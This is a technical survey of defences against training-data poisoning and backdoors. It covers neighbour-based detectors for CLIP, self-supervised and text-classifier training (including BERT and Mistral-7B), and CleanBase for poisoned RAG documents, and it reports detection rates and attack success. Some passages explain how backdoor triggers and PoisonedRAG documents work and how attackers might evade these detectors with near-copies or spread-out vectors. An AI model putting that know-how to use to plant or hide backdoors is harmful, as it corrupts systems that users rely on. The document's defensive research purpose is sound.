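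For each attack, the researchers trained a model on the poisoned data and extracted its image vectors. They then compared each picture with the other pictures and the captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs, with k = 16. The table gives the AUC for five of the attacks and two image networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Cognitive Distillation, one of the baselines, finds the smallest part of a picture that leaves the model's output unchanged. Isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to isolate each sample.

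| Network and attack | Cognitive Distillation | Isolation forest | k-dist | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, patch | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, clean-label patch | 0.487 | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| ResNet-50, faint overlay | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, three triggers with different targets | 0.953 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
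| ResNet-50, one targeted picture | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ViT-B/16, patch | 0.084 | 0.884 | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.953 |
| ViT-B/16, clean-label patch | 0.503 | 0.547 | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| ViT-B/16, faint overlay | 0.964 | 0.892 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.845 |
| ViT-B/16, three triggers with different targets | 0.517 | 0.731 | 0.783 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| ViT-B/16, one targeted picture | 0.546 | 0.819 | 0.957 | 0.985 | 0.982 |

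All three local scores did well with ResNet-50, and comparing a sample with its neighbours barely improved on distance alone. The comparison helped against some attacks and hurt against others when the network was ViT-B/16. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data, regardless of which network the defender plans to train.

ResNet-50 results were similar on two other collections, CC12M and RedCaps, although SLOF's AUC fell to about 0.89 on the clean-label attack. Two more baselines were usually much weaker: the detection step of SafeCLIP (a method for training CLIP safely on poisoned data) and a method that looks for samples with unusually low training loss.

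The high AUCs still leave many false alarms. To catch 95% of the patched pictures, SLOF with ResNet-50 would have to flag 0.25% of the clean ones. That is about 5,750 clean pictures for 219 poisoned ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged pictures would be poisoned.

Huang and colleagues tested the score as a defence by deleting the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, about 230,000 pairs, and retraining ResNet-50 models from scratch. Clean accuracy is low throughout because CC3M is a small dataset for image-text training.

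| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| One targeted picture | 100.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 16.3% |

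Deleting 1% of the data was enough to defend against the patch backdoor. Some of the deleted clean pictures were useless, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which may be why accuracy hardly fell.

Scoring took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, against 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. Training the first model on the poisoned data took about another 100 GPU-hours per attack, and retraining takes a similar amount, so scoring is a small part of the total compute.

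### The birthday cake in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also scored CC3M without adding any poison. The highest-scoring samples included similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption about candles in the form of a number icon. There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the data. This was a larger share than they had needed for a deliberate patch attack, so they suspected the cake had become an unintended backdoor.

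To test this, they searched for a pattern that would pull any picture's vector towards the cake caption. When added to ordinary test pictures, the pattern worked 92% of the time on their own CC3M model and 99% of the time on a public model that the OpenCLIP project had trained on CC12M. As a control, they ran the same search with a caption about a great white shark, and the two resulting patterns worked 45% and 13% of the time.

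The test shows that a cake-like pattern can dominate the models' representation of a picture, but it is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it appears from the percentages. The search for the cake pattern began from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches began from random noise. A model that has learned to recognise cakes should match a pasted cake with a caption about cake, even if it wasn't trained on 798 near-copies. A fairer control would begin from a picture of a shark, or use a cake that appears only a few times in the data.

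The repetition is clear, but it raises a question about the detector. 798 similar pictures should be close neighbours of one another, yet they were among the most isolated samples.

### How random batches make poison look isolated

This is probably because a batch contains so few pictures of the same kind. A batch of 2,048 pairs contains an average of only 0.7 of the 798 cake pictures, so a cake picture usually has no other in its batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains an average of 0.2 poisoned pictures, and a given poisoned picture is the only one in its batch about 81% of the time. When it is, its 16th-nearest neighbour is clean, so k-dist measures the distance between the poison and the clean data.

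A kNN graph of the whole dataset would give very different results from random batches. The clearest case is the targeted attack, whose roughly 230 poisoned pairs all contain the same picture and so have the same image vector. With k = 16, every copy would have a k-dist of zero in the full graph and would rank among the least isolated samples. In random batches, k-dist had an AUC of almost 1.

Huang and colleagues used batches to save computation, but this also changes the scale of the comparison. The 16th neighbour in a batch of 2,048 corresponds roughly to the 18,000th in a dataset of 2.3 million. To get a similar result from the whole dataset, a defender would need a k larger than the number of poisoned samples.

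In the example of twelve samples on a line, raising k from 3 to 4 makes the stray at 11 a neighbour of the poisoned copy at 20.1, whose k-dist jumps from 0.2 to 9.1. But the copy's SLOF only rises from 0.78 to 1.03, because the other copies' k-dists jump as well. The stray's SLOF is about 3 for both values of k. So k-dist can expose a group as soon as k reaches the group's size, while SLOF can do so only when k is large enough for clean samples to make up much of the neighbourhood.

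The next table shows Huang and colleagues' results at increasing poisoning rates with the patch trigger and ResNet-50. They also tested LID alone as a score, treating high values as suspicious.

| Pairs poisoned | Poisoned pairs per batch, on average | k | AUC, k-dist | AUC, SLOF | AUC, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 16 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
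| 1% | 20 | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 102 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The last two rows fit the explanation. With about 205 poisoned pictures in a batch and k = 16, SLOF was only a little better than guessing, and raising k above 205 restored its performance. LID's ranking reversed completely as poison became more common. An AUC of zero means every poisoned picture scored below every clean one, so a defender who didn't know the poisoning rate wouldn't know which end of the ranking to delete.

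The rows for 1% and 5% don't fit so well. These batches had enough poisoned pictures to fill a list of 16 neighbours, yet k-dist separated the poison perfectly. Either many of the neighbours were clean, or the poisoned pictures were further from one another than clean pictures usually are from their neighbours. The second is plausible if the patch appears on varied pictures and the model still represents some of their other content. Huang and colleagues did not test this by varying the pictures.

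Variety among the poisoned pictures should matter little at the lowest poisoning rates, as the repeated picture in the targeted attack shows. Once a batch contains more than k poisoned pictures, k-dist depends on how much they differ from one another, so an attacker could make them look less isolated by using near-copies.

### Dense poison in image-only training

Other work on contrastive learning treats a crowded neighbourhood as the sign of a poisoned sample. It covers SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, which use pictures without captions. These methods train a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture, such as two different crops.

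Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned CIFAR-10 and measured the average distance between pictures in the trained network's vector space. When the averages were rescaled so that the smallest was 0 and the largest was 1, the average among poisoned pictures was 0, while the average for every clean class was 0.56 or more. They therefore clustered the training data by density and deleted the densest clusters.

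With 1% of the pictures poisoned, DBSCAN, a fast clustering method, flagged 96.6% of the poison and 10.2% of the clean data. After retraining, the attack still worked 13.3% of the time. A stricter setting flagged only 0.4% of the clean data but also only 80.1% of the poison, and the attack then worked 43.8% of the time. With 5% poisoned, the stricter setting flagged 97.8% of the poison, but the roughly 55 pictures it missed were enough for the attack to work 59.8% of the time. OPTICS, a slower method, flagged 99.6% of the poison at the 1% rate with no false alarms, but took 1.5 hours instead of about ten seconds.

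*DIFT*, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2026, looks for poisoned samples in dense neighbourhoods while the network is still training. After each pass through the data, it computes k-dist for every picture and defines local density as 1/k-dist. The densest pictures become candidates, which is the opposite of the rule in the CLIP study.

Some clean pictures are also tightly packed, so measuring density is only the first step. The defender supplies ten trusted pictures per class, called anchors. For each candidate, DIFT calculates the average distance to each class's anchors and keeps the smallest average. A clean picture should be near the anchors of at least one class, so DIFT treats candidates with large values as poison. It repeats the test after each pass, keeping as suspects only the pictures it flags every time, until the set of suspects stops changing.

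This finds the core of the poisoned group but misses many samples at its edges. DIFT therefore spreads suspicion from the flagged pictures to similar ones, using the anchors as clean seeds. It then briefly trains the network to push the flagged pictures' vectors apart, and finishes training on the rest of the data.

The table gives attack success for SimCLR with 1% of the pictures poisoned. The trigger changed two of the frequencies that make up a picture. "Pruning" means removing parts of the network that are unusually sensitive to changes in the input.

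| Data | No defence | DBSCAN and retraining | The same, plus pruning | DIFT | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% | 50.2% | 45.9% |

DIFT cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 5.3% across all nine combinations of dataset and training method. Much of this reduction comes from the repair step rather than the density score. Without the step that pushes the flagged vectors apart, the CIFAR-10 attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time.

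Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that poison should be dense, but it adds little to the observation. Their bound on the distance between two samples depends on the poisoned share γ through a term proportional to 1 − γ²(1 − 1/C), where C measures the strength of the trigger. With γ = 0.01, even an infinitely strong trigger lowers this term by only 0.01%. They derive a second bound for pairs of poisoned pictures, but they assume that the trigger brings the pictures' vectors closer together, which is close to what they are trying to explain.

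### Whether the two findings conflict

The two methods flag opposite ends of the same score, but they apply it in different settings.

| | CLIP study | DIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pictures with captions | Pictures only |
| Poisoned share | Mostly 0.01% to 0.1% | 1% |
| Where it looks for neighbours | Random batch of 2,048 pairs | Whole training set |
| Poisoned samples among them | About 0.2 to 2 | 500 on CIFAR-10 |
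| When it computes the score | After training | After each pass during training |
| Sign of poison | Large k-dist | Small k-dist, far from clean anchors |

In most of these experiments, the poisoned pictures could be arranged in the same way. Huang and colleagues themselves describe them as tightly clustered and far from clean data. DIFT uses density to find the tight clustering and anchors to find the distance from clean data. In a small random batch, a poisoned picture is separated from the rest of its group, so it is still far from clean data but no longer in a tight cluster. If Zhu and colleagues had computed k-dist in batches of 100 pictures, with an average of one poisoned picture in each, the poison might well have looked sparse.

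The batch cannot be the whole explanation, because the patched pictures in the CLIP study still had sparse neighbourhoods at rates of 1% and 5%. The triggers may also play a part. Li and colleagues found that as a trigger gets stronger, the vectors of poisoned pictures retain less information about the original pictures. A strong trigger could therefore bring the vectors of varied pictures close together, while a weaker one would leave them spread out. The studies also differ in which pictures are poisoned. In DIFT's setting, the attacker poisons only pictures of the target class, which already resemble one another, but most of the CLIP attacks had no such restriction. No experiment in either study separates these causes.

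Another of Li and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with DIFT's anchor test. They drew equal numbers of pictures from each class and from the poison, then found which of these were nearest to other clean pictures in the target class. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of these neighbours were poisoned, roughly the same share as came from the target class. Poison this close to a clean class shouldn't stand out by its distance from that class's anchors. It evidently did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but a defender can't count on this for every attack.

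As with PPR, a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate could try several values of k. The k-dist of a tight, isolated group would jump once k reached the size of the group, but this would also happen with repeated clean pictures, such as the birthday cakes. CleanBase uses a related idea to search for dense groups of documents.

### Scores from an outside encoder

The CLIP study and DIFT both take their vectors from a network that has trained on the poisoned samples, which gives them an advantage over filters that use an outside encoder.

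In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used 19 attacks on image-text models to test filters that are applied before training. One filter, which they call Detect-CLIP, appears to be the method of Huang and colleagues. On average, it removed 7.4% of the poison and 3.8% of the clean data. On a patch backdoor, it removed 4.8% of the poison and 5.0% of the clean data, no better than deleting samples at random. This suggests that the near-perfect scores in the CLIP study may not hold with different vectors. It doesn't contradict that study, because the two tests used different attacks and probably different encoders.

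TraceGuard itself uses captions in place of class labels. It finds the ten pictures nearest to a given picture and averages the cosine similarity between its caption and theirs:

S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ cos(tᵢ, tⱼ)

where tᵢ is the vector of picture i's caption and j runs over the picture's k nearest neighbours. A patched picture of a dog with a banana caption would score low, because the pictures around it have captions about dogs. Like a label vote, the score misses a patch on real pictures of bananas.

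TraceGuard combines this score with five others, including one for repeated phrases. On average it removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. It also removed 5% to 20% of the data in datasets that contained no poison. In a test of one attack, BadCLIP++, at different poisoning rates, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. Huang and colleagues' detector worked at rates of 0.1% or lower, but only after a model had learned the backdoor.

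## Spreading suspicion from a few seeds: SEEP

A defender who wants to run PPR from poisoned seeds must first find some poisoned samples. *SEEP* (short for "seed and propagation"; He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) finds them automatically by recording how confidently a text classifier predicts each training label as it learns. It then flags the seeds' nearest neighbours in representation space, then the neighbours of those, and stops when the additions lie too far from the seeds. SEEP doesn't use a random walk, but it seems to be the method most similar to poison-seeded PPR that anyone has tested on text training data.

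### Why a network learns the trigger quickly

A trigger predicts the attacker's label by itself, so a network can learn it faster than the many different clues it needs for ordinary samples.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) measured training loss, the penalty for giving a sample's label a low probability, under nine attacks. The loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the data), and faster still when the attack was stronger or there was more poison. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that poisoned samples had larger gradients, which are the weight changes that would reduce each sample's loss. These gradients also had a higher signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that they agreed more with one another. This fits the idea that all the poisoned samples train the model to make the same association.

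The pattern has exceptions. *BackdoorBench* found that in some BadNets attacks, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned samples than on clean ones, although the backdoor worked well in the end. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* also points out that a low average loss can hide individual poisoned samples with a high loss. Some clean samples are also easy to learn. Learning speed is therefore a poor way to separate poisoned from clean samples across a whole dataset, but a defender who only needs seeds can take just the samples learned fastest.

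### Choosing the seeds

He and colleagues train a classifier on the suspect data for E epochs. After each epoch e, they record the probability pₑ that the classifier gives to a sample's own label, and they score the sample by

μ = (1/E) Σₑ 1/(1 − pₑ)

The 1% of samples with the highest scores become the seeds.

The fraction magnifies differences between probabilities close to 1. Suppose text A gets a probability of 0.99 after each of three epochs, while text B gets 0.9, 0.999 and 0.9999. A has the higher plain average, 0.990 against 0.966, but B has a much higher SEEP score, 3,670 against 100, most of which comes from its last epoch. Near-certainty at any point in training therefore raises the score more than early learning does, which should help with triggers that take a while to learn.

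The choice of 1% came from a trial with one attack on one dataset, in which the samples in the top 5% were typically poisoned. The final results also limit how many seeds can have been clean, because SEEP never unflags a seed. In the best case, SEEP started from 673 seeds and flagged about 16 clean samples in total, so at least 97% of the seeds must have been poisoned. For attacks where SEEP flagged thousands of clean samples, the same reasoning gives no useful limit on the number of clean seeds.

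### Growing the set and stopping

The second stage takes its vectors from the classifier's final hidden layer after the last epoch. In each round, SEEP flags the five nearest unflagged neighbours, by Euclidean distance, of every sample flagged so far. One round can therefore make the flagged set up to six times as large, but in practice it grows by less because many flagged samples share neighbours. This stage does not use labels.

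To decide when to stop, He and colleagues estimate how densely the seeds fill each part of the space. They centre a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve on every seed and average the curves. After each round, they average this density over the newly flagged samples, and they stop when that average drops below 10⁻⁸.

This rule judges each round by an average, so a few new samples very close to the seeds can keep the process going even if the others are far away. The algorithm as printed also keeps the round that fails the test. The threshold can't be reused for other vectors, because the scale of a density depends on the number of dimensions. With the software's default curve width of 1, the density of BERT-base's full 768-entry vectors could never exceed about 10⁻³⁰⁷, so the published value presumably applies to vectors compressed to far fewer dimensions.

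The type of density estimate also matters. When He and colleagues switched to a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the seeds with a few curves, one attack on film reviews succeeded 51.0% of the time after filtering, up from 29.4%.

### Tests on four text datasets

The experiments used film reviews (SST-2, 67,349 training texts), tweets labelled as offensive or not (OLID, 11,916), news articles on four topics (AG News, 108,000), and question-sentence pairs labelled by whether the sentence answers the question (QNLI, 100,000). In the main tests, He and colleagues poisoned 20% of the texts and fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model, as the classifier for three epochs.

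They tried four triggers: rare strings such as "cf" (a text version of BadNets), a fixed sentence (InsertSent), an unusual sentence structure (Syntactic), and a pattern of synonyms chosen by a trained model (LWS). The table covers InsertSent and LWS. Its last column gives the attack's success rate on a model trained only on clean data. Even that model sometimes makes the mistake the attacker wants by accident, so a defence can't be expected to push the rate much lower.

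| Data and attack | Poison missed | Clean texts flagged | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, InsertSent | 0.00% | 0.03% | 100.0% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| SST-2, LWS | 9.53% | 5.73% | 97.7% | 29.4% | 22.4% |
| OLID, InsertSent | 0.04% | 10.09% | 100.0% | 34.6% | 34.2% |
| OLID, LWS | 6.33% | 1.26% | 94.4% | 76.9% | 49.6% |
| AG News, InsertSent | 0.11% | 22.95% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
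| AG News, LWS | 0.62% | 10.55% | 99.2% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| QNLI, InsertSent | 0.00% | 0.29% | 100.0% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| QNLI, LWS | 0.25% | 0.50% | 99.2% | 15.6% | 13.4% |

SEEP stopped InsertSent completely on all four datasets and did about as well against rare words. Accuracy on clean text changed by no more than 0.9 points in any of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack. LWS was harder to stop. On AG News, SEEP missed only about 130 of 21,600 poisoned articles, but the attack still worked 20.1% of the time, so those 130 were apparently enough to preserve part of the backdoor.

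The number of false alarms varies a lot. SEEP flagged nearly 20,000 clean AG News articles under InsertSent. He and colleagues explain that the poisoned articles in this dataset tended to lie further apart, so the search presumably had to pass through clean data to reach them. Under the Syntactic and LWS attacks, some poisoned texts were mixed in with clean ones, and SEEP could not flag those poisoned texts without also flagging many clean ones.

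Activation clustering did much worse, even though it deleted as many texts as SEEP. On average, it missed 52% to 100% of the poisoned texts, depending on the dataset. The defence from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which trains the model to unlearn the samples first flagged as suspicious, was more erratic. It cut the success rate of LWS to 0.0% on AG News and 0.2% on QNLI, better than SEEP, but had no effect on OLID.

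He and colleagues also tested SEEP against LWS with less poison. With 1% of samples poisoned, SEEP reduced the attack's success rate from 83.9% to 26.3% on SST-2 and from 95.1% to 29.6% on QNLI. At that rate there are as many seeds as poisoned texts, so at any lower rate some seeds must be clean. If 250 samples in a million were poisoned, the top 1% would contain 10,000 seeds, at least 97.5% of them clean. A defender looking for poison that rare would need a much smaller seed set, and these experiments don't show whether the highest-scoring samples would still be poisoned. SEEP also picks seeds when nothing is poisoned, so it always deletes some samples.

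In tests of LWS with six models, from BERT-base to the much larger Mistral-7B, attack success after filtering ranged from 16.8% to 34.4% on SST-2 and from 7.2% to 15.6% on QNLI.

### What each stage contributes

To test whether the second stage was necessary, He and colleagues compared SEEP with a version that uses only the confidence scores. This version deletes the same number of texts as SEEP, starting with the highest-scoring texts. The table shows attack success after retraining.

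| Data and attack | No defence | Confidence scores alone | SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, InsertSent | 100.0% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| QNLI, InsertSent | 100.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| SST-2, LWS | 97.7% | 95.6% | 29.4% |
| QNLI, LWS | 99.2% | 48.8% | 15.6% |

The confidence scores were enough for InsertSent because a fixed sentence is an easy clue, and the model became very confident about nearly all the texts that contained it. They were not enough for LWS, and on SST-2 they hardly weakened the attack. He and colleagues suggest that the model needs longer to link a pattern of synonyms to the label. It became very confident about only some of the poisoned texts, but many of the others had vectors close to theirs, so the neighbour search could find them.

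The second stage depends heavily on good seeds. When the seeds were the texts with the highest plain average probability, SEEP flagged 26% of the clean SST-2 texts under InsertSent and still missed 21% of the poison. Under LWS on QNLI, it flagged 88% of the clean texts, or about 70,000. The researchers attribute this to a small fraction of clean texts among the seeds.

### Greedy growth and PPR on one example

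SEEP grows its set of flagged samples greedily. It never unflags a sample, and in the next round it treats that sample's neighbours as suspect as a seed's neighbours. PPR averages over paths and keeps returning to the original seeds, so a sample reached by accident has little influence on the scores of other samples.

The following comparison is derived from the two rules and is not a reported experiment. Suppose four poisoned samples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and six clean ones at 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. SEEP adds the two nearest unflagged neighbours of each flagged sample and uses the stopping rule as printed, with curves of width 1. PPR runs on the union graph with k = 2 and α = 0.15. Each method runs twice, first with the poisoned samples at 1 and 2 as seeds, then with the clean sample at 14 mistakenly added to them.

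| Sample | Greedy, correct seeds | PPR, correct seeds | Greedy, one wrong seed | PPR, one wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, at 1 and 2, each | seed | 0.319 | seed | 0.213 |
| Poisoned, at 0 and 3, each | flagged in round 1 | 0.181 | flagged in round 1 | 0.121 |
| Clean, at 10 and 11, each | flagged in round 2 | 0 | flagged in round 2 | 0.020 |
| Clean, at 12 | not flagged | 0 | flagged in round 2 | 0.041 |
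| Clean, at 13 | not flagged | 0 | flagged in round 1 | 0.083 |
| Clean, at 14 | not flagged | 0 | wrong seed | 0.102 |
| Clean, at 15 | not flagged | 0 | flagged in round 1 | 0.067 |

With correct seeds, the greedy rule finds all the poison in one round. In the next round it still has to add the nearest unflagged samples, however distant, so it adds the clean ones at 10 and 11. Their density fails the test and growth stops, but the printed algorithm keeps them. If it discarded that last round, it would flag all the poisoned samples and no clean ones.

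The wrong seed does more damage because the greedy rule flags the clean samples on either side of it and has flagged the entire dataset after two rounds. The stopping rule doesn't prevent this, because the density estimate includes a curve centred on the wrong seed, which makes the clean samples around it look close to known poison.

In PPR, a third of the total score starts at the wrong seed and stays among the clean samples. All four poisoned samples still rank above every clean one, but the lowest of them scores only 0.121, against 0.102 for the wrong seed. If one of the two correct seeds were missing, or if the same total score were split among more poisoned samples, the wrong seed could easily rank first.

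Greedy growth has an advantage when the poison forms several groups. It always takes the nearest unflagged samples, so unlike a PPR walk, it can cross a gap that no edge of the kNN graph spans.

### Ways to limit the damage from bad seeds

TraceGuard, the image-text filter of Li and colleagues, also starts with an automatically chosen set of suspects, but it can later drop some of them. It looks for short pieces of text that are common among the suspects and rare in the rest of the data. The samples containing such text can then replace the original set, which adds poison that the first step missed and removes clean samples. On one attack against a vision-language model, this step and the final choice between candidate sets raised the share of poison found from 5% to 100% and cut the share of clean data flagged from 20.1% to 4.4%. SEEP expands its set by general similarity, which Li and colleagues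 avoided because it could add clean samples about the same subject.

A defender can also have people check the seeds. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that experts have confirmed a handful of images as poisoned or clean. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, these were two poisoned images and 20 clean ones, two from each class. Every other image i then gets the score

gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)yⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)

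where j runs over the checked images, sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity, and yⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The constant τ controls how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE deletes an image if its score is at least 0.5, so the two poisoned seeds must together outweigh all 20 clean ones. Nothing spreads beyond this single step, and newly flagged images don't influence the rest. The vectors come from a network that Han and colleagues trained on a different image collection, using the same formula to predict ordinary class labels.

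Against three clean-label attacks without triggers, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Between 35% and 51% of the images it deleted were clean. On the same poisoned data, Deep k-NN found an average of only 19 to 219 of the 500, so the near-perfect results in its own paper must have depended on that paper's set-up. SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, which still worked 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90% or more.

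The choice of clean seeds mattered more than their number. SAGE deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when the seeds covered all classes equally, but 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues drew them without regard to class. Unrepresentative seeds also biased TrustRank.

The weak point is the checking. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. Their method needs more careful forensic work than those annotators did, although only on a few images.

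### Seeded propagation on recommender data

A test from October 2026 shows how propagation can fail when the seeds are guesses. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied recommenders, which use the items in a user's history to predict the next item the user will want. The attacker adds fake users to the training data so that the trained model promotes a chosen item.

To see whether a defender could spot the fake users, Zhang and colleagues ran Fraudulent Action Propagation, a 2015 detector that spreads suspicion over a graph linking users to items. It started from five users, chosen for their activity, their number of links and the rarity of their items, without using any knowledge of who was fake. After 100 iterations, they set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of genuine users.

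It caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fake users across three datasets, two poisoning rates (0.5% and 1%) and two ways of building the graph. Flagging users at random would have caught about 1%.

The result doesn't show which part of the method failed. If all five starting users were genuine, suspicion spread from the wrong places, and even a well-separated group of fakes would have escaped detection. If some were fake, the graph didn't connect them closely enough to the other fakes. Zhang and colleagues give no propagation result for an older attack, which would have shown whether the detector works on this kind of data. The graph links users through shared items rather than similar vectors, so a kNN graph of the same users might behave differently.

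They compared the new attack with an older one, Bandwagon, using the model's own vectors. They scored each vector by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the average of the data, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction.

| Data | AUC, older attack | AUC, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Office products | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Industrial products | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Short videos | 0.94 | 0.71 |

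The vectors therefore still held some information about the new attack. A defender could choose seeds by such a score, as SEEP chooses them by confidence, and might do better than with the five users in this test. But with at most 1% of histories fake and an AUC of about 0.7, most of the top-ranked histories would probably still be genuine.

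## Looking for dense groups: CleanBase

CleanBase looks for groups of very similar documents and needs no seeds. It scans the documents a language model searches when answering a question, not training samples, so a malicious document affects an answer without changing the model. CleanBase is still relevant to poisoned training data because it tests a kNN graph against an attacker who plants several coordinated documents.

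### Why malicious documents resemble one another

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever finds the documents closest to a user's question and passes both to the language model. An attacker who can add documents to the collection chooses a target question and a false answer, then writes documents that the retriever will pick and that push the model towards that answer. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CleanBase* that attackers usually insert several documents per question so that most of the retrieved documents are malicious.

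These documents all have to be close to the same question, which limits how far apart they can be. If two vectors each have cosine similarity c with the question, their similarity to each other is at least 2c² − 1. This minimum is 0.81 when c is 0.95, but only 0.28 when c is 0.8, so an attacker can spread them out somewhat.

Existing attacks rarely use that freedom. The version of PoisonedRAG for attackers who can't see the retriever begins every document with the target question. The simplest attack in the tests repeats one instruction word for word.

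### From similar documents to cliques

CleanBase uses Contriever-msmarco, an encoder trained for search, to turn each document into a vector. It then links each document to the k = 10 others with the highest cosine similarity. By default, it builds a union graph.

It then keeps only unusually strong edges. It samples half of the edges, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and removes every edge that doesn't exceed

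τ = μ + zσ

with z = 2.5. Finally, it looks for cliques, which are sets of at least three documents that are all linked to one another, and flags every document in one. Since any larger clique contains a triangle, this is the same as flagging every document that belongs to a triangle.

Suppose the similarities have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which puts the threshold at 0.90. Five malicious documents with similarities of 0.95 to one another are flagged, but so are three versions of the same encyclopaedia article with similarities of 0.93. Two malicious documents on their own are not flagged, however similar they are.

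CleanBase relies mainly on the threshold to avoid flagging clean documents. When Jin and colleagues left it out, CleanBase flagged more than 99% of clean documents, because almost every document in a kNN graph with k = 10 belongs to some triangle. The neighbour lists also help. A version without them, which linked any pair above a stricter threshold, flagged about 26% of the clean documents in a collection of financial texts.

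### Detection and false alarms

The tests used six public collections and nine attacks. The table covers the PoisonedRAG version described above, with five malicious documents for each of 100 target questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Collection | Clean documents | Malicious documents found | FPR | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
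| SciFact (science) | 5,183 | 100.0% | 0.1% | about 5 | 99% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 8,674 | 94.0% | 1.1% | about 95 | 83% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 95.6% | 0.8% | about 460 | 51% |
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 90.4% | 1.8% | about 48,000 | 0.9% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99.0% | 4.0% | about 209,000 | 0.2% |
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 5,416,568 | 87.0% | 3.4% | about 184,000 | 0.2% |

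CleanBase found most of the malicious documents in every collection, but in the large collections almost all the documents it flagged were clean. Two detectors that read each document separately did worse overall. PromptGuard flagged 27.9% of clean documents on average, while DataSentinel flagged 0.4% of them but missed 98.4% of the malicious documents in this attack.

Deleting the flagged documents cut the attack's average success rate across the six collections from 52.7% to 8.3%. On HotpotQA, the rate fell from 97% to 6%.

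To measure the effect of the false alarms, Jin and colleagues wrote questions from clean documents that at least one of the three detectors had flagged. After CleanBase cleaned the collections, the retriever found the source document for 85.0% of these questions, down from 93.8%. The quality score for the final answers fell only from 83.4 to 82.8, which they attribute to other documents containing the same information. However, this score compares the vectors of two answers and can be high even for poor answers. After PromptGuard cleaned the collections, the retriever found the source for only 10.3% of the questions, yet the score was still 73.8.

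The paper also proves upper bounds on both error rates, but the bound on false positives may be too loose to help with large collections. It depends on p, the probability that two documents not written for the same attack exceed the threshold. With k = 10 and p = 0.01, one of its terms,

1 − (1 − p)^(k(k − 1)/2)

is already 36%. For NQ, the whole bound exceeds 100% unless p is below about two in a million. The proof also treats similarities as independent, whereas two pages that both resemble a third usually resemble each other. That is how harmless duplicates form triangles.

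### Union or mutual edges

For every attack, Jin and colleagues compared the union rule with the stricter mutual rule, which requires each document to be among the other's listed nearest neighbours. The table gives averages over the six collections.

| Attack | Union: missed | Union: FPR | Mutual: missed | Mutual: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated instruction | 0.0% | 1.9% | 19.7% | 1.8% |
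| Mixed instruction templates | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever known | 34.2% | 1.9% | 34.2% | 1.8% |
| GASLITEing | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Phantom | 16.5% | 1.6% | 44.6% | 0.4% |
| All nine attacks | 6.6% | 1.9% | 13.4% | 1.5% |

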